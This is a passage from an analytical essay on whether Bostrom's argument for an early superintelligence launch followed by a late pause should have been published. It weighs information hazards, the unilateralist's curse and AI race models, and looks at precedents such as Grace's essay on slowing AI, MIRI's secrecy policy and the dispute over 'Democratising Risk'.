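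Companies can use these unreleased models to build stronger ones, which complicates Bostrom's final pause. In his models, the danger comes when developers deploy a system at full scale, and a pause delays that deployment. But a company could delay every release and still move quickly towards superintelligence inside its own data centres. To prevent this, a pause would have to limit how developers use a model from the moment they finish training it. Anthropic's 14-day wait does this while allowing safety research to continue, which is how Bostrom intends researchers to use the time.

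Governments would also have to prepare during Phase 1, when Bostrom wants developers to move fast. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to stop before people know whether they will need it. This is compatible with Bostrom's advice in principle, but the faster companies go, the less time legislators have to pass a law and diplomats have to negotiate with China.

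The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no setup, though preparation would make the rules work better and cost less. A longer pause would need an agreement with China, which would take more work. According to Parekh, Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. This resembles the slow berthing Bostrom recommends, but it doesn't stop the company from developing stronger models.

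## How could publishing a strategic analysis do harm?

The companies and governments that would have to carry out a late pause can read the arguments about when to launch. Publishing those arguments could change the launch date or make a pause less likely, even if every calculation in them is correct.

### A recipe and an argument

Bostrom (2009), in *Information Hazards*, listed dozens of ways true information can do harm. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, someone with the right training who learns that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing people towards something they could already have found. Anyone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and experts who discuss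 the most dangerous ones in public shorten the search.

An analysis of timing contains nothing that would help anyone build superintelligence, so it isn't a data hazard. It could be an idea hazard if it shows readers for the first time that people who care only about their own lifespan may have reason to accept a large risk of extinction. The attention hazard is probably greater, because the idea is easy to work out. Everyone knows that people will die while waiting for superintelligence, and calculating the break-even risk in the simplest model takes one line of algebra. But few officials or executives would do this themselves, and a paper by a famous philosopher draws their attention to it. Bostrom warned against assuming that an idea can do no further harm once it is public.

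A recipe for a weapon gives people an ability they lacked, while an argument changes what they want to do with the abilities they have. An argument is less dangerous in some ways, because it has to persuade people and critics can answer it if it is bad. A terrorist can follow a recipe without agreeing with anything in it, and a rebuttal wouldn't stop the recipe from working. But the terrorist still has to find materials and make the weapon work. The leading AI companies already have the staff and chips to act on an argument, so persuading their leaders could be enough.

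Some harms depend on what readers already believe. In Bostrom's example of an *ideological hazard*, a man believes he must do whatever a certain scripture commands. If it commands him to drink seawater, truthfully telling him so harms him. Similarly, in the simplest timing model, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%. A reader who thinks only life expectancy matters could conclude from this that a 90% risk is fine. Bostrom suggests that when the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more information.

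A *biasing hazard* comes from information that triggers a bias. Bostrom cites an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then guessed how many countries there are in Africa. Those who saw a higher number tended to guess higher, even though they knew the number was irrelevant. A figure of 97% could have the same effect. Someone who would have refused a 5% risk may come to see 20% as moderate, even if they don't accept the model.

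The way an analysis is presented can also do harm. Bostrom calls it an *evocation hazard* when the way someone expresses a point provokes reactions that dry prose would not. For example, a comparison with heart surgery may persuade readers who would have questioned the same claim if it were written as a formula.

### From publication to harm

Bostrom meant only to list these harms, not to estimate how common or serious they are. Publishing an argument about timing could plausibly do harm in at least four ways.

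A developer that already wants to hurry could use the argument to reassure doubtful employees or an undecided regulator, even if it changed none of its leaders' minds. Bostrom noted in 2009 that clever people can use what they know about philosophy and bias to explain away inconvenient facts. He later added that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful whether or not they are. An argument that allows only careful developers to go ahead may therefore hold back very few developers.

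People may also repeat the conclusion without its assumptions. The basic model's threshold for acceptable risk, 18.6%, holds only if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. If it removes 50% a year, the threshold is 3.4%. Someone who remembers only the higher threshold could overestimate the acceptable risk by a factor of more than five.

Leaving out the final pause would do more damage. In Bostrom's five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50%, people who skip Phase 1 launch at a risk of 19.5% if they then pause for the model's optimal length of time, and at 50% if they don't pause.

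Publication could also do harm by changing what rivals expect of each other. Suppose two countries would each prefer to wait if the other did too. Waiting together is worth 10 to each of them, launching is worth 6 whatever the other does, and waiting while the other launches is worth nothing. Each should wait only if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to wait. If both are 70% confident, both wait. If a widely read case for launching early lowers their confidence to 50%, both launch, although neither has changed its own view of the risk.

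This is a *norm hazard* in Bostrom's terms, because it damages a practice that depends on people's expectations of one another. His example is honesty, which benefits people in a country with little corruption but not where everyone expects to be cheated. But publishing a persuasive case for a late pause would prevent the rush if it raised both countries' confidence from 50% to 70%.

Publication could also make promises harder to believe, which Bostrom calls a *commitment hazard*. If everyone can calculate that a government's own citizens would gain from a launch at a 10% risk, its rivals have less reason to trust its promise to wait until the risk falls to 1%.

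Finally, a public case for accepting a high risk could harden opposition. People who already suspect AI companies of gambling with their lives might take it as confirmation and refuse any compromise that ends in a launch. They might then campaign for a permanent ban instead of a well-designed pause that they could have won.

### What people gain from publication

Publication lets other people find mistakes. A reader, for example, spotted the wrong entry in Bostrom's table of waiting times. Outside criticism is especially useful on this subject because events correct errors too late. Bostrom (2016) observes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that developers can more easily fool themselves about an AI's safety than about its abilities, since they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Someone who estimates the chance that a launch kills everyone gets no such feedback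 before the launch.

Publishing also lets the public take part in a decision that could kill them. If officials and companies weigh lives against delay only in private, outsiders can't tell whether they counted future generations or assumed that everyone would get the new medicine. Bostrom wrote in *Information Hazards* that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that "secrecy breeds corruption".

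Staying silent can also do harm. Bostrom worried that serious academics avoid subjects that attract cranks for fear of being mistaken for cranks themselves. If careful researchers also avoided the question of timing because it seemed dangerous, they would leave it to people who worry less about the danger or have a product to sell.

More publicity doesn't always improve a discussion, though. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates. The study found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, and the quality of debate seemed to fall. This supports letting people argue about drafts in private, but not hiding the reasons for a final decision.

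How much publication matters, good or bad, depends on what would happen without it. If someone else would publish the same argument next month, publishing now brings the harm and the benefit forward by only a month. The author then mainly influences how people first see the argument, including how prominent its assumptions are. This probably describes timing arguments better than it describes new weapons, because the simplest timing argument is so easy to rediscover.

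### Ten careful people

Even well-meaning people can publish too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem, which arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Suppose ten researchers have the same analysis, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmless, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

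With *N* people who each have a chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 50 people each have a 10% chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 99.5%. Nobody in the example is selfish or reckless, but the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and in a larger group that person's view is likely to be further from the truth.

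Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The winning bidder has the highest estimate of an item's worth, and so has probably overestimated it. Armstrong (2016) starts from the same comparison in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* and points out that the other bidders may include everyone in the world with any interest in the item.

The 65% figure assumes that the ten researchers make mistakes independently. Researchers in one field read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors tend to coincide. If they always made the same mistake, the chance of publication would be 10%. But academics win jobs and prizes by publishing first, which gives each of them a reason to underestimate the harm. If each had a 20% chance of making a mistake, and the mistakes were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would publish.

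### Three remedies and their cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias towards acting. They suggest three ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy is for the ten researchers to compare their evidence and reasoning, which should remove some of the mistakes. But they may not know who else has the idea, and people often still disagree after a full discussion. Sharing the details can also be what they are trying to avoid.

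Another remedy is for each person to allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large this allowance should be when the true value of an action and the error in each person's estimate both follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1.

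With the higher bar, the chance that at least one of four people releases an analysis with a true value of −1 falls from 50% to about 9%. The chance that at least one releases a useful analysis, with a value of +0.5, also falls, from 99% to 77%. The loss of useful analyses is much greater if an author overestimates how many others could publish. A lone author who used the bar for four people would release the useful analysis only 31% of the time, instead of 69%.

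The last remedy is to leave the decision to the group, or to someone who acts for it, while keeping one's own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt that rule. A more realistic option is to follow existing institutions, as when scientific journals agreed to screen papers that might help someone make biological weapons. People could also vote. If at least six of the ten researchers must approve publication, the chance that they wrongly publish falls from 65% to about 1 in 7,000, again assuming their mistakes are independent.

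Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may be skewed because it excludes people who thought the action was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability to take it. For example, a poll of researchers who have written about launch dates would leave out everyone who chose not to write about them, as well as nearly all the people a launch could kill.

All these remedies can suppress true and useful work. The same arithmetic applies when any member of a group can block something. If each of ten reviewers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a valuable analysis dangerous, and any one can veto publication, the group will suppress about 65% of valuable analyses.

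Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access presumably thought the papers shouldn't be leaked, so under a simple reading of the principle, he would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier scholars were so deferential that extra boldness did good, and that scientists today may need more restraint.

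The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did good by acting alone, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that punishment, loyalty and habit already discourage dissent enough. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a publication should point to a specific harm it would do. That is a fair demand for an argument about when to develop superintelligence, since critics can name specific harms and others can judge how likely they are.

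A commenter on the post raised a more relevant objection here, which is that the mathematics assumes everyone is estimating the same thing, the common good, and that they differ only through error. But people who disagree about launch dates often have different values. If nine researchers give great weight to future generations and the tenth puts living people first, the tenth isn't necessarily mistaken, and a vote would only show which moral view is more popular in that group.

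Another commenter advised people to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that they should form their own views but take important actions together. This suits a company deciding whether to launch, but it is less useful to an author, because publishing is both a way of thinking aloud and the action being decided on.

### When rivals know too much

Information can also make a race more dangerous even when everyone understands it correctly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, and a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of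 causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

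| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first case, teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, take full precautions, because cutting corners adds too little to their chance of winning to justify the danger. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader can work out how careful it can be without letting the runner-up overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

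In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about each other than when they have partial or full information. But when enmity is low, as in the second case, full information can be safer than partial information. The number of teams can matter more than what they know. In the third case, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% even when they know nothing about each other.

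This result doesn't count directly against publishing an analysis of timing, because such an analysis doesn't reveal how capable anyone is. It counts more against having companies publish how capable their models are so that everyone knows when to pause. But teams in the model can't make agreements. Real companies that agreed to pause would need information to check on each other, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

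In their model, less enmity never makes the race less safe. Publishing an analysis could reduce the danger if it convinced rivals that they would all share in the cures whoever launched first, but could increase the danger if it convinced them that the winner would take everything.

### Which kinds of openness help

In the openness paper, Bostrom separates what developers might share and reaches a different verdict on each:

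| What developers share | Effects he expects | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Outsiders can help and correct biases | "Seems unambiguously good" |
| Science and source code | Benefits spread sooner, but rivals catch up | Costs less early than late |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare, but the race may intensify | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals trust each other more | Generally welcome |

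He worries about sharing source code mainly because competitors with the same code could overtake a leader that paused for safety work. Publishing a strategic analysis doesn't have this effect because it gives nobody better software. It is closest to openness about risk analysis and plans, which he favours most.

But he was considering what developers disclose about themselves. When a company publishes its plan to pause, rivals learn something about its intentions. Strategic analysis could do less for trust, because a philosopher's case for launching early doesn't show what any developer intends and gives rivals reason to wonder who agrees with it.

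Bostrom also describes a dispute over how widely to share forecasts. Some people want to inform mainly experts and officials, because they think the public debate over genetically modified crops in Europe held back useful technology. Others think AI is too important to leave to programmers, executives and government insiders. He doesn't settle the dispute, but sharing an analysis of when to develop superintelligence privately has a drawback, because the experts most likely to receive it include the people racing to develop the technology.

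Whether speeding up AI does harm depends on the same questions as when to launch it. Suppose a publication brings the launch forward by a month, when the risk from launching is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of that risk each year. Losing a month of safety work would add about 14 million expected deaths among people now alive, while a cure arriving a month earlier would save about four million. If safety work removed only a hundredth of the risk each year, the lost month would add about 1.3 million expected deaths, and the publication would do existing people more good than harm.

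### Second-guessing

An author who worries about readers' reactions may be tempted to recommend something other than what they believe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this "second-guessing" and gives an example he takes from Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology. Haggstrom (2014) sets out the steps of the argument in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*. Some future technology is very dangerous, and people need a long time to prepare for it. They will start preparing only when society takes the technology seriously, which will happen only once a large effort to build it is under way. An earlier effort will take longer to succeed, because it has less existing technology to build on. So people should start building the technology immediately, because that gives them the most time to prepare.

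One argument for developing a dangerous technology sooner is that seeing it would make people take its risks seriously. The argument isn't absurd, since many people began to take AI risk seriously only after AI companies had made impressive products. But it depends on five premises about how other people will behave. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time. If the public didn't react as predicted, the world would have a dangerous technology sooner and be no better prepared for it.

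Bostrom thinks the effects of a public message are hard to predict because people ignore it, misunderstand it or use it for their own purposes, and it can "bounce around like a pinball". This is a reason to doubt confident claims that a timing analysis will cause either a rush or a pause.

He also objects on moral grounds. When everyone tries to outwit everyone else, their efforts mostly cancel out, and it becomes harder to learn what people really think or to be believed when speaking honestly. Haggstrom shares this worry and says he often deliberately makes statements that aren't strategically optimal, because he dreads a public debate in which nobody can tell what anyone believes.

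Haggstrom also shows how easily such reasoning can be self-serving. He thought slower progress towards AGI would usually be safer, yet he had worked on projects that aimed to create it. He defended this by saying his presence raised the share of AI researchers who cared about safety, but admitted he might be deluding himself.

Withholding an analysis can also require guessing how readers will respond. Someone who withholds a sound argument usually has to predict that readers will misunderstand or misuse it and that they won't find it elsewhere in a worse form, whereas someone who withholds the genome of a virus needs to predict only that a person with bad intentions could use it. An author can avoid much of this guesswork by saying what they believe and stating their assumptions prominently.

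This doesn't mean people should publish everything. But Bostrom suggests in *Information Hazards* that the best case for a firm commitment to openness may rest on a norm hazard. The habit of telling the truth is fragile, and people could destroy it by making exceptions whenever the truth seems inconvenient.

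## How have researchers handled earlier analyses of AI strategy?

Many people who feared that AI would wipe out humanity spent years hardly discussing whether to slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace wrote that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. People around her talked about not speeding AI up, and about how developers might coordinate later. But when someone suggested actively slowing AI down now, they usually answered "of course not" and then avoided thinking about it further. Grace acknowledged that she knew only her own part of a large field.

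Grace thought people applied a double standard. They would spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, then dismiss a slowdown as too ambitious because it meant coordinating a lot of people.

### Why people avoided the subject

Some of the reasons Grace had heard were doubts that a slowdown could work, since other countries might race ahead, regulators might not understand the technology, and a delay of a few years might achieve nothing. People also worried about what would happen if they argued for one in public. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". According to Grace, Yudkowsky worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading companies. Both were guessing how an audience would react, the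 kind of reasoning Bostrom calls second-guessing.

She also listed motives she thought people would find harder to defend. One was the wish to live long enough to benefit. If advanced AI arrived later, future generations would be fine, but people now alive might end up "dying as our ancestors did while on the cusp of a utopian eternity". She had also heard people argue that safety work goes best just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should get as close to it as they can and then stop. Bostrom built his 2026 paper around these two ideas, which AI safety researchers had been discussing at least three years earlier.

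Grace answered the point about long lives by suggesting that narrower AI could also do a lot for medicine. She found the case for a late pause plausible but thought it could easily be wrong, and she knew of no decisive analysis. Some people said that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, and she replied that societies do it all the time. By her account, US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

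She objected most strongly to the idea that calling for caution would betray AI researchers. Surveys showed that many of them were worried about extinction too. If people were afraid that AI companies would retaliate, she wanted them to say "we might get punished" instead of describing caution as disloyal. People can have good reasons to avoid punishment, but it would harm them and their allies, so they shouldn't present it as a danger to the public.

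### Can talk of a race start one?

Grace also thought people accepted the idea of an AI race too readily. She used a simple game to show that it depends on the risk. Two players each own ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If they survive and only one of them built, the builder takes the other's ten units. One player's average results are:

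| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other. With these numbers, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. If the chance of destruction were below 45%, both would always want to build, and if it were above 90%, neither ever would.

In the middle range, a widely believed forecast of a race could therefore start one, but an author could also prevent a race by convincing both sides that the risk is above 90%. Grace made up the numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured how much a published forecast changes what rivals expect of each other.

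In a more elaborate model, Grace found a case where one side should put all its effort into safety even though its rival puts everything into speed. Unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom in this example, but half of each side's safety work also protects the other. The careful side gives up any chance of winning, but its work gets the reckless rival halfway to full safety. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't help each other like this, which is one reason that model gives such bleak results. Grace found that the answer changed with many of the inputs, and concluded only that racing isn't obviously the best response to a race.

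The following year she made the case to a wider audience in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023). She argued that AI differs from an ordinary arms race, which one side can in theory win, because the winner may be the AI itself.

### What happened after Grace published

Slowing AI down soon became a much more common goal. One researcher who had read an early draft of Grace's essay later wrote that he and many others changed strategy around the time it came out. He found its influence hard to judge but guessed it was large.

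The timing makes Grace's influence hard to separate from other causes, and most of the change might have happened without her. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier and followed it with the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Grace also wrote that other people had recently come to share her view.

The backlash that people feared seems to have been milder than expected. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By 2026 many AI company employees were asking for ways to slow research. The public argument didn't turn AI researchers as a group against the people making it, although signing a statement commits a company to little and some developers still oppose a slowdown.

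The same researcher did see a drawback. Many of the arguments that won support for slowing AI were about jobs, copyright or disinformation, and he thought they would apply equally to a lot of useful technology. He felt pressure to ally himself with people who made these arguments, and found it hard to do so without mixing up his beliefs with theirs. This is some evidence for Bostrom's warning that people use a public message for their own purposes, though it is only one person's impression of the debate.

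### Secret by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that it would keep most of its results inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. This reversed the normal practice among researchers, who publish unless they have a reason not to.

The policy covered technical research into new foundations for AI that people could understand and control. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained that nobody could tell in advance whether such work would also help developers build more capable AI. He thought an AI safety discovery like interval arithmetic would be fine to share, because interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation without making computers any faster. But he thought MIRI's ideas might turn out, possibly many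 years later, to be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of the methods that can.

Soares also thought secrecy would help the research itself. MIRI's staff had noticed that they flinched away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't had time to think through. In closed retreats, where they knew nothing would get out, they reported thinking more freely. They also saved the time they would have spent explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, who he believed had gained little from MIRI's papers anyway.

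MIRI expected keeping results private to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from other scientists and more difficulty recruiting staff and raising money. Soares also recognised that the longer MIRI withheld a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent group of its kind to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios the decision was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

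### What the secrecy achieved

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its main private research project had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or his team had done the work badly.

Outsiders can learn very little about the policy from this. They can't tell whether MIRI found something dangerous, in which case secrecy may have prevented harm, or had nothing to protect. An adviser to donors made this point in 2019, when he listed a failure to produce anything publishable as one possible reason for MIRI's silence. Donors still gave MIRI more than $6 million in 2020, so the fundraising problem it had expected wasn't severe.

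Publishing failed research can also help others avoid repeating it. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* called MIRI's secrecy understandable, but complained that in some areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or why it hadn't worked.

The best account of the drawbacks of secrecy is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023). Kwa was part of a small team that worked with Soares from September 2022. He recalls that Soares wouldn't tell the team most of his detailed ideas about how AI thinks, because they were too close to insights that could make AI more capable. The team needed Soares's approval to pass on what he did tell them. They were free to share their own ideas, but the project's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, so it was hard to say whose idea was whose. Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing anything.

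The team feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread to other safety researchers and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up work on stronger AI. Kwa came to believe that they didn't have enough evidence for this and should have shared more. The outside researcher they eventually talked to pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa suggests that such a team could work in public until it starts to produce impressive results, and only then go private.

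Kwa blames the team's inexperience and its difficulty communicating with Soares as well as secrecy, and wasn't sure that full access to Soares's ideas would have made the project succeed. A colleague who joined later disputed the general impression Kwa gave. But the delayed criticism is a specific harm caused by secrecy, and nobody has described an equally specific harm that MIRI's policy prevented.

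### Rules that people can follow

Some of Kwa's trouble came from unclear rules. The AI safety company Conjecture tried to avoid this by labelling every project secret, private or public. *Conjecture internal infohazard policy* lets staff share secret projects only with named individuals, private ones with chosen groups and public ones with anyone. Staff who are unsure ask the project leader or an appointed coordinator.

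Conjecture restricts access to its secrets even among its own staff, because secrets get harder to keep as more people know them. If 30 people each have a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, independently of one another, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%.

Grace describes how, around the time of the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues wanted to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Some researchers sent papers to journals to get credit for making a discovery first, but asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. This arrangement weakens the incentive to publish before a rival does, but it would suit a technical discovery better than an argument about when to launch superintelligence, which can influence the decision only if people read it.

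### MIRI goes public

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It had largely given up hope that researchers would solve the technical problem in time.

MIRI had also changed its mind about the public. Until recently, it had thought an international agreement even less likely than a technical solution. In early 2023, Yudkowsky gave a widely heard podcast interview and called for a worldwide moratorium in *TIME* magazine. Bourgon writes that the public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected, and that their responses were "pretty reasonable". Later that year, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, where the majority leader began by asking those present for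 their P(doom).

The good reception of the *TIME* article is the clearest example here of people learning that they had misjudged an audience. Grace had correctly guessed a few months earlier that convincing people wouldn't be very hard. The reception shows that people would listen, but it didn't produce a moratorium, so it doesn't show that publicity made AI safer. One commenter on Bourgon's announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

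Even while MIRI withheld technical results, it published its views on how dangerous the situation was and what might be done about it. It treated ideas that could help someone build AI differently from arguments about whether to build it, so its experience is also a poor precedent for keeping strategic analysis secret.

### When the danger is to the field's funding

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp met a different kind of resistance with their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk", which argued that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method and criticised some of the field's leading thinkers. Much of the field's money came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

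Cremer wrote that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over whether to publish their paper. More than 20 people reviewed it, and they published the 28th version. Many reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the paper. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions, and by her account some tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Senior scholars told the pair privately that anyone who criticised central figures in effective altruism might be unable to get grants from the movement.

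This worry can be public-spirited, because if work on existential risk makes a catastrophe less likely, a paper that scares away its funders could do real harm. But the scholars who gave the warning worked in the field and could lose their own grants, so they had a personal reason to find it convincing. Cremer also says that reviewers demanded far more evidence from her and Kemp than the field had asked of its accepted ideas. If so, this suggests that some reviewers were protecting a position, since a worry about weak or harmful research would apply to orthodox papers too.

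The people Cremer criticises haven't given their side of the story under their own names. She admitted she didn't know whether funders would retaliate. The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, answered her publicly within days. He said he was sorry the authors had gone through this and offered to fund more criticism of the movement's ideas. His offer is evidence against the scholars' fear of retaliation, but it doesn't show how other funders would have behaved.

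People can censor themselves even if the threat is imaginary. Cremer says many people in the movement thanked her in private, and that some who had reached the same conclusions asked her not to name them. She wanted the movement to protect whistleblowers and to "stop classifying everything as info hazards".

### Who judged the danger

The three main cases differ in what people feared and who made the decision:

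| Case | What people feared | Who decided | Evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a slowdown | Angering AI researchers | Individuals, mostly by habit | Little sign of a general backlash; no measure of Grace's own influence |
| MIRI's private research | Helping others build stronger AI | MIRI's leaders | No known harm prevented; a team member reports costs |
| "Democratising Risk" | Losing funders | The authors, against some colleagues' advice | No proof that funders would have retaliated |

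In each case, the people who judged the danger also benefited from silence. Safety researchers kept their friendships with people at AI companies, MIRI's staff avoided the work of explaining themselves, and the senior scholars protected their grants. Their fears may still be justified, and authors have interests too, since publication brings them credit and attention. But these conflicts of interest are a good reason to ask someone with less at stake for a second opinion.

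Nobody in these cases planned a way to check whether they were right. They could have written down beforehand what they expected readers to do, by when, and what would change their own minds. Byrnes came closest, because he predicted AI researchers' reaction specifically enough for others to compare his prediction with what happened.

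## Should Bostrom's analysis have been published as it was?

Bostrom had good reason to publish his analysis, but he should have stated more of its limits in the abstract. Critics complained that he published such an argument at all, that he framed it misleadingly, that he released the analysis for living people without the one for future generations, and that others would misuse his argument. Answering one of these complaints often doesn't answer the others.

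### Publishing the argument at all

Few critics said outright that Bostrom shouldn't have published the paper, but a commenter on his LessWrong post and Haggstrom came close. The commenter dismissed as straw men most of the ways Bostrom said a pause could backfire, and told him "you really aren't helping with this paper". Haggstrom counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his views on AI, but writes that the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. He asks Bostrom to take responsibility for choosing to study this question first, though not to withdraw the paper.

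Keeping the paper private would probably not have kept the argument from anyone who wanted it. Bostrom's name and tables gave the argument more authority, but he didn't introduce it. In 2022, Katja Grace described both the wish to live long enough to benefit from AI and the case for a late pause. Charles Jones had already calculated how much extinction risk longer lives could justify. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. According to Haggstrom, Bostrom also hinted at his new conclusions in an October 2025 interview.

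Publication can even restrain people who already justify building AGI by its benefits to those now alive, because it gives them a precise argument to check in place of a vague one. One commenter had the impression that this justification is common, and thought that made the view worth working out. Suppose a developer reasons only that people are dying, so the company should hurry. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, that developer should wait more than nine years. The developer would also learn that most of the case for hurrying depends on a forecast about medicine.

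Matthew Barnett praised Bostrom for breaking what he called a major taboo on LessWrong against acknowledging how a pause would harm living people. Barnett predicted that readers would receive the paper badly as a result. Another commenter called this a straw man, arguing that many LessWrong readers dread losing their own families to AI and don't think only of people in the far future.

Readers criticised the paper heavily, but this is weak evidence for a taboo, because most critics objected to what Bostrom had left out, such as future generations, cryonics and other routes to a longer life. Hardly anyone denied that people will die during a delay. Grace's essay supports Barnett better, because she listed the wish to live long enough among the motives she thought people would find hard to defend. If many people have this motive but seldom admit it, an author who states it openly gives others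 a chance to answer it.

### Conclusions without an "if"

Oliver Habryka agreed that working out what a moral view implies can be valuable. But he thought an author doing this should write in the form "if you had belief X, then Y would make sense", and that Bostrom kept slipping into claims about what is true all things considered. His main example comes from the paper's conclusion, where Bostrom writes, without any "if", that the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence is surgery for a fatal condition, not Russian roulette.

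Habryka also wanted the central assumption stated up front. Bostrom answered, "More up front than in the title?", referring to his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. Habryka replied that the subtitle doesn't describe a person-affecting view, because existing people care about future people too. His objection is fair, because a reader unfamiliar with the philosophical term could easily suppose that "considerations for existing people" include a couple's hope for grandchildren, which Bostrom's models leave out.

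The passage Habryka cites as an example looks better in context. Bostrom opens the same paragraph by saying that he has taken a person-affecting perspective and left the impersonal one for future work. He also qualifies his first results, writing that launching would increase expected lifespan "from a mundane person-affecting perspective". But Habryka seems right that Bostrom never spends a paragraph on why someone might reject that perspective. The closest he comes is a footnote mentioning that people may have preferences about future generations.

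The limits are therefore in the paper, but readers can easily miss them. Bostrom puts the surgery comparison in the first sentence of the abstract and mentions the person-affecting stance only in the second. At the end, he writes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy, but then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to anyone who wants a practical upshot. Many readers will remember this slogan, which is effectively a policy recommendation, and forget the disclaimer.

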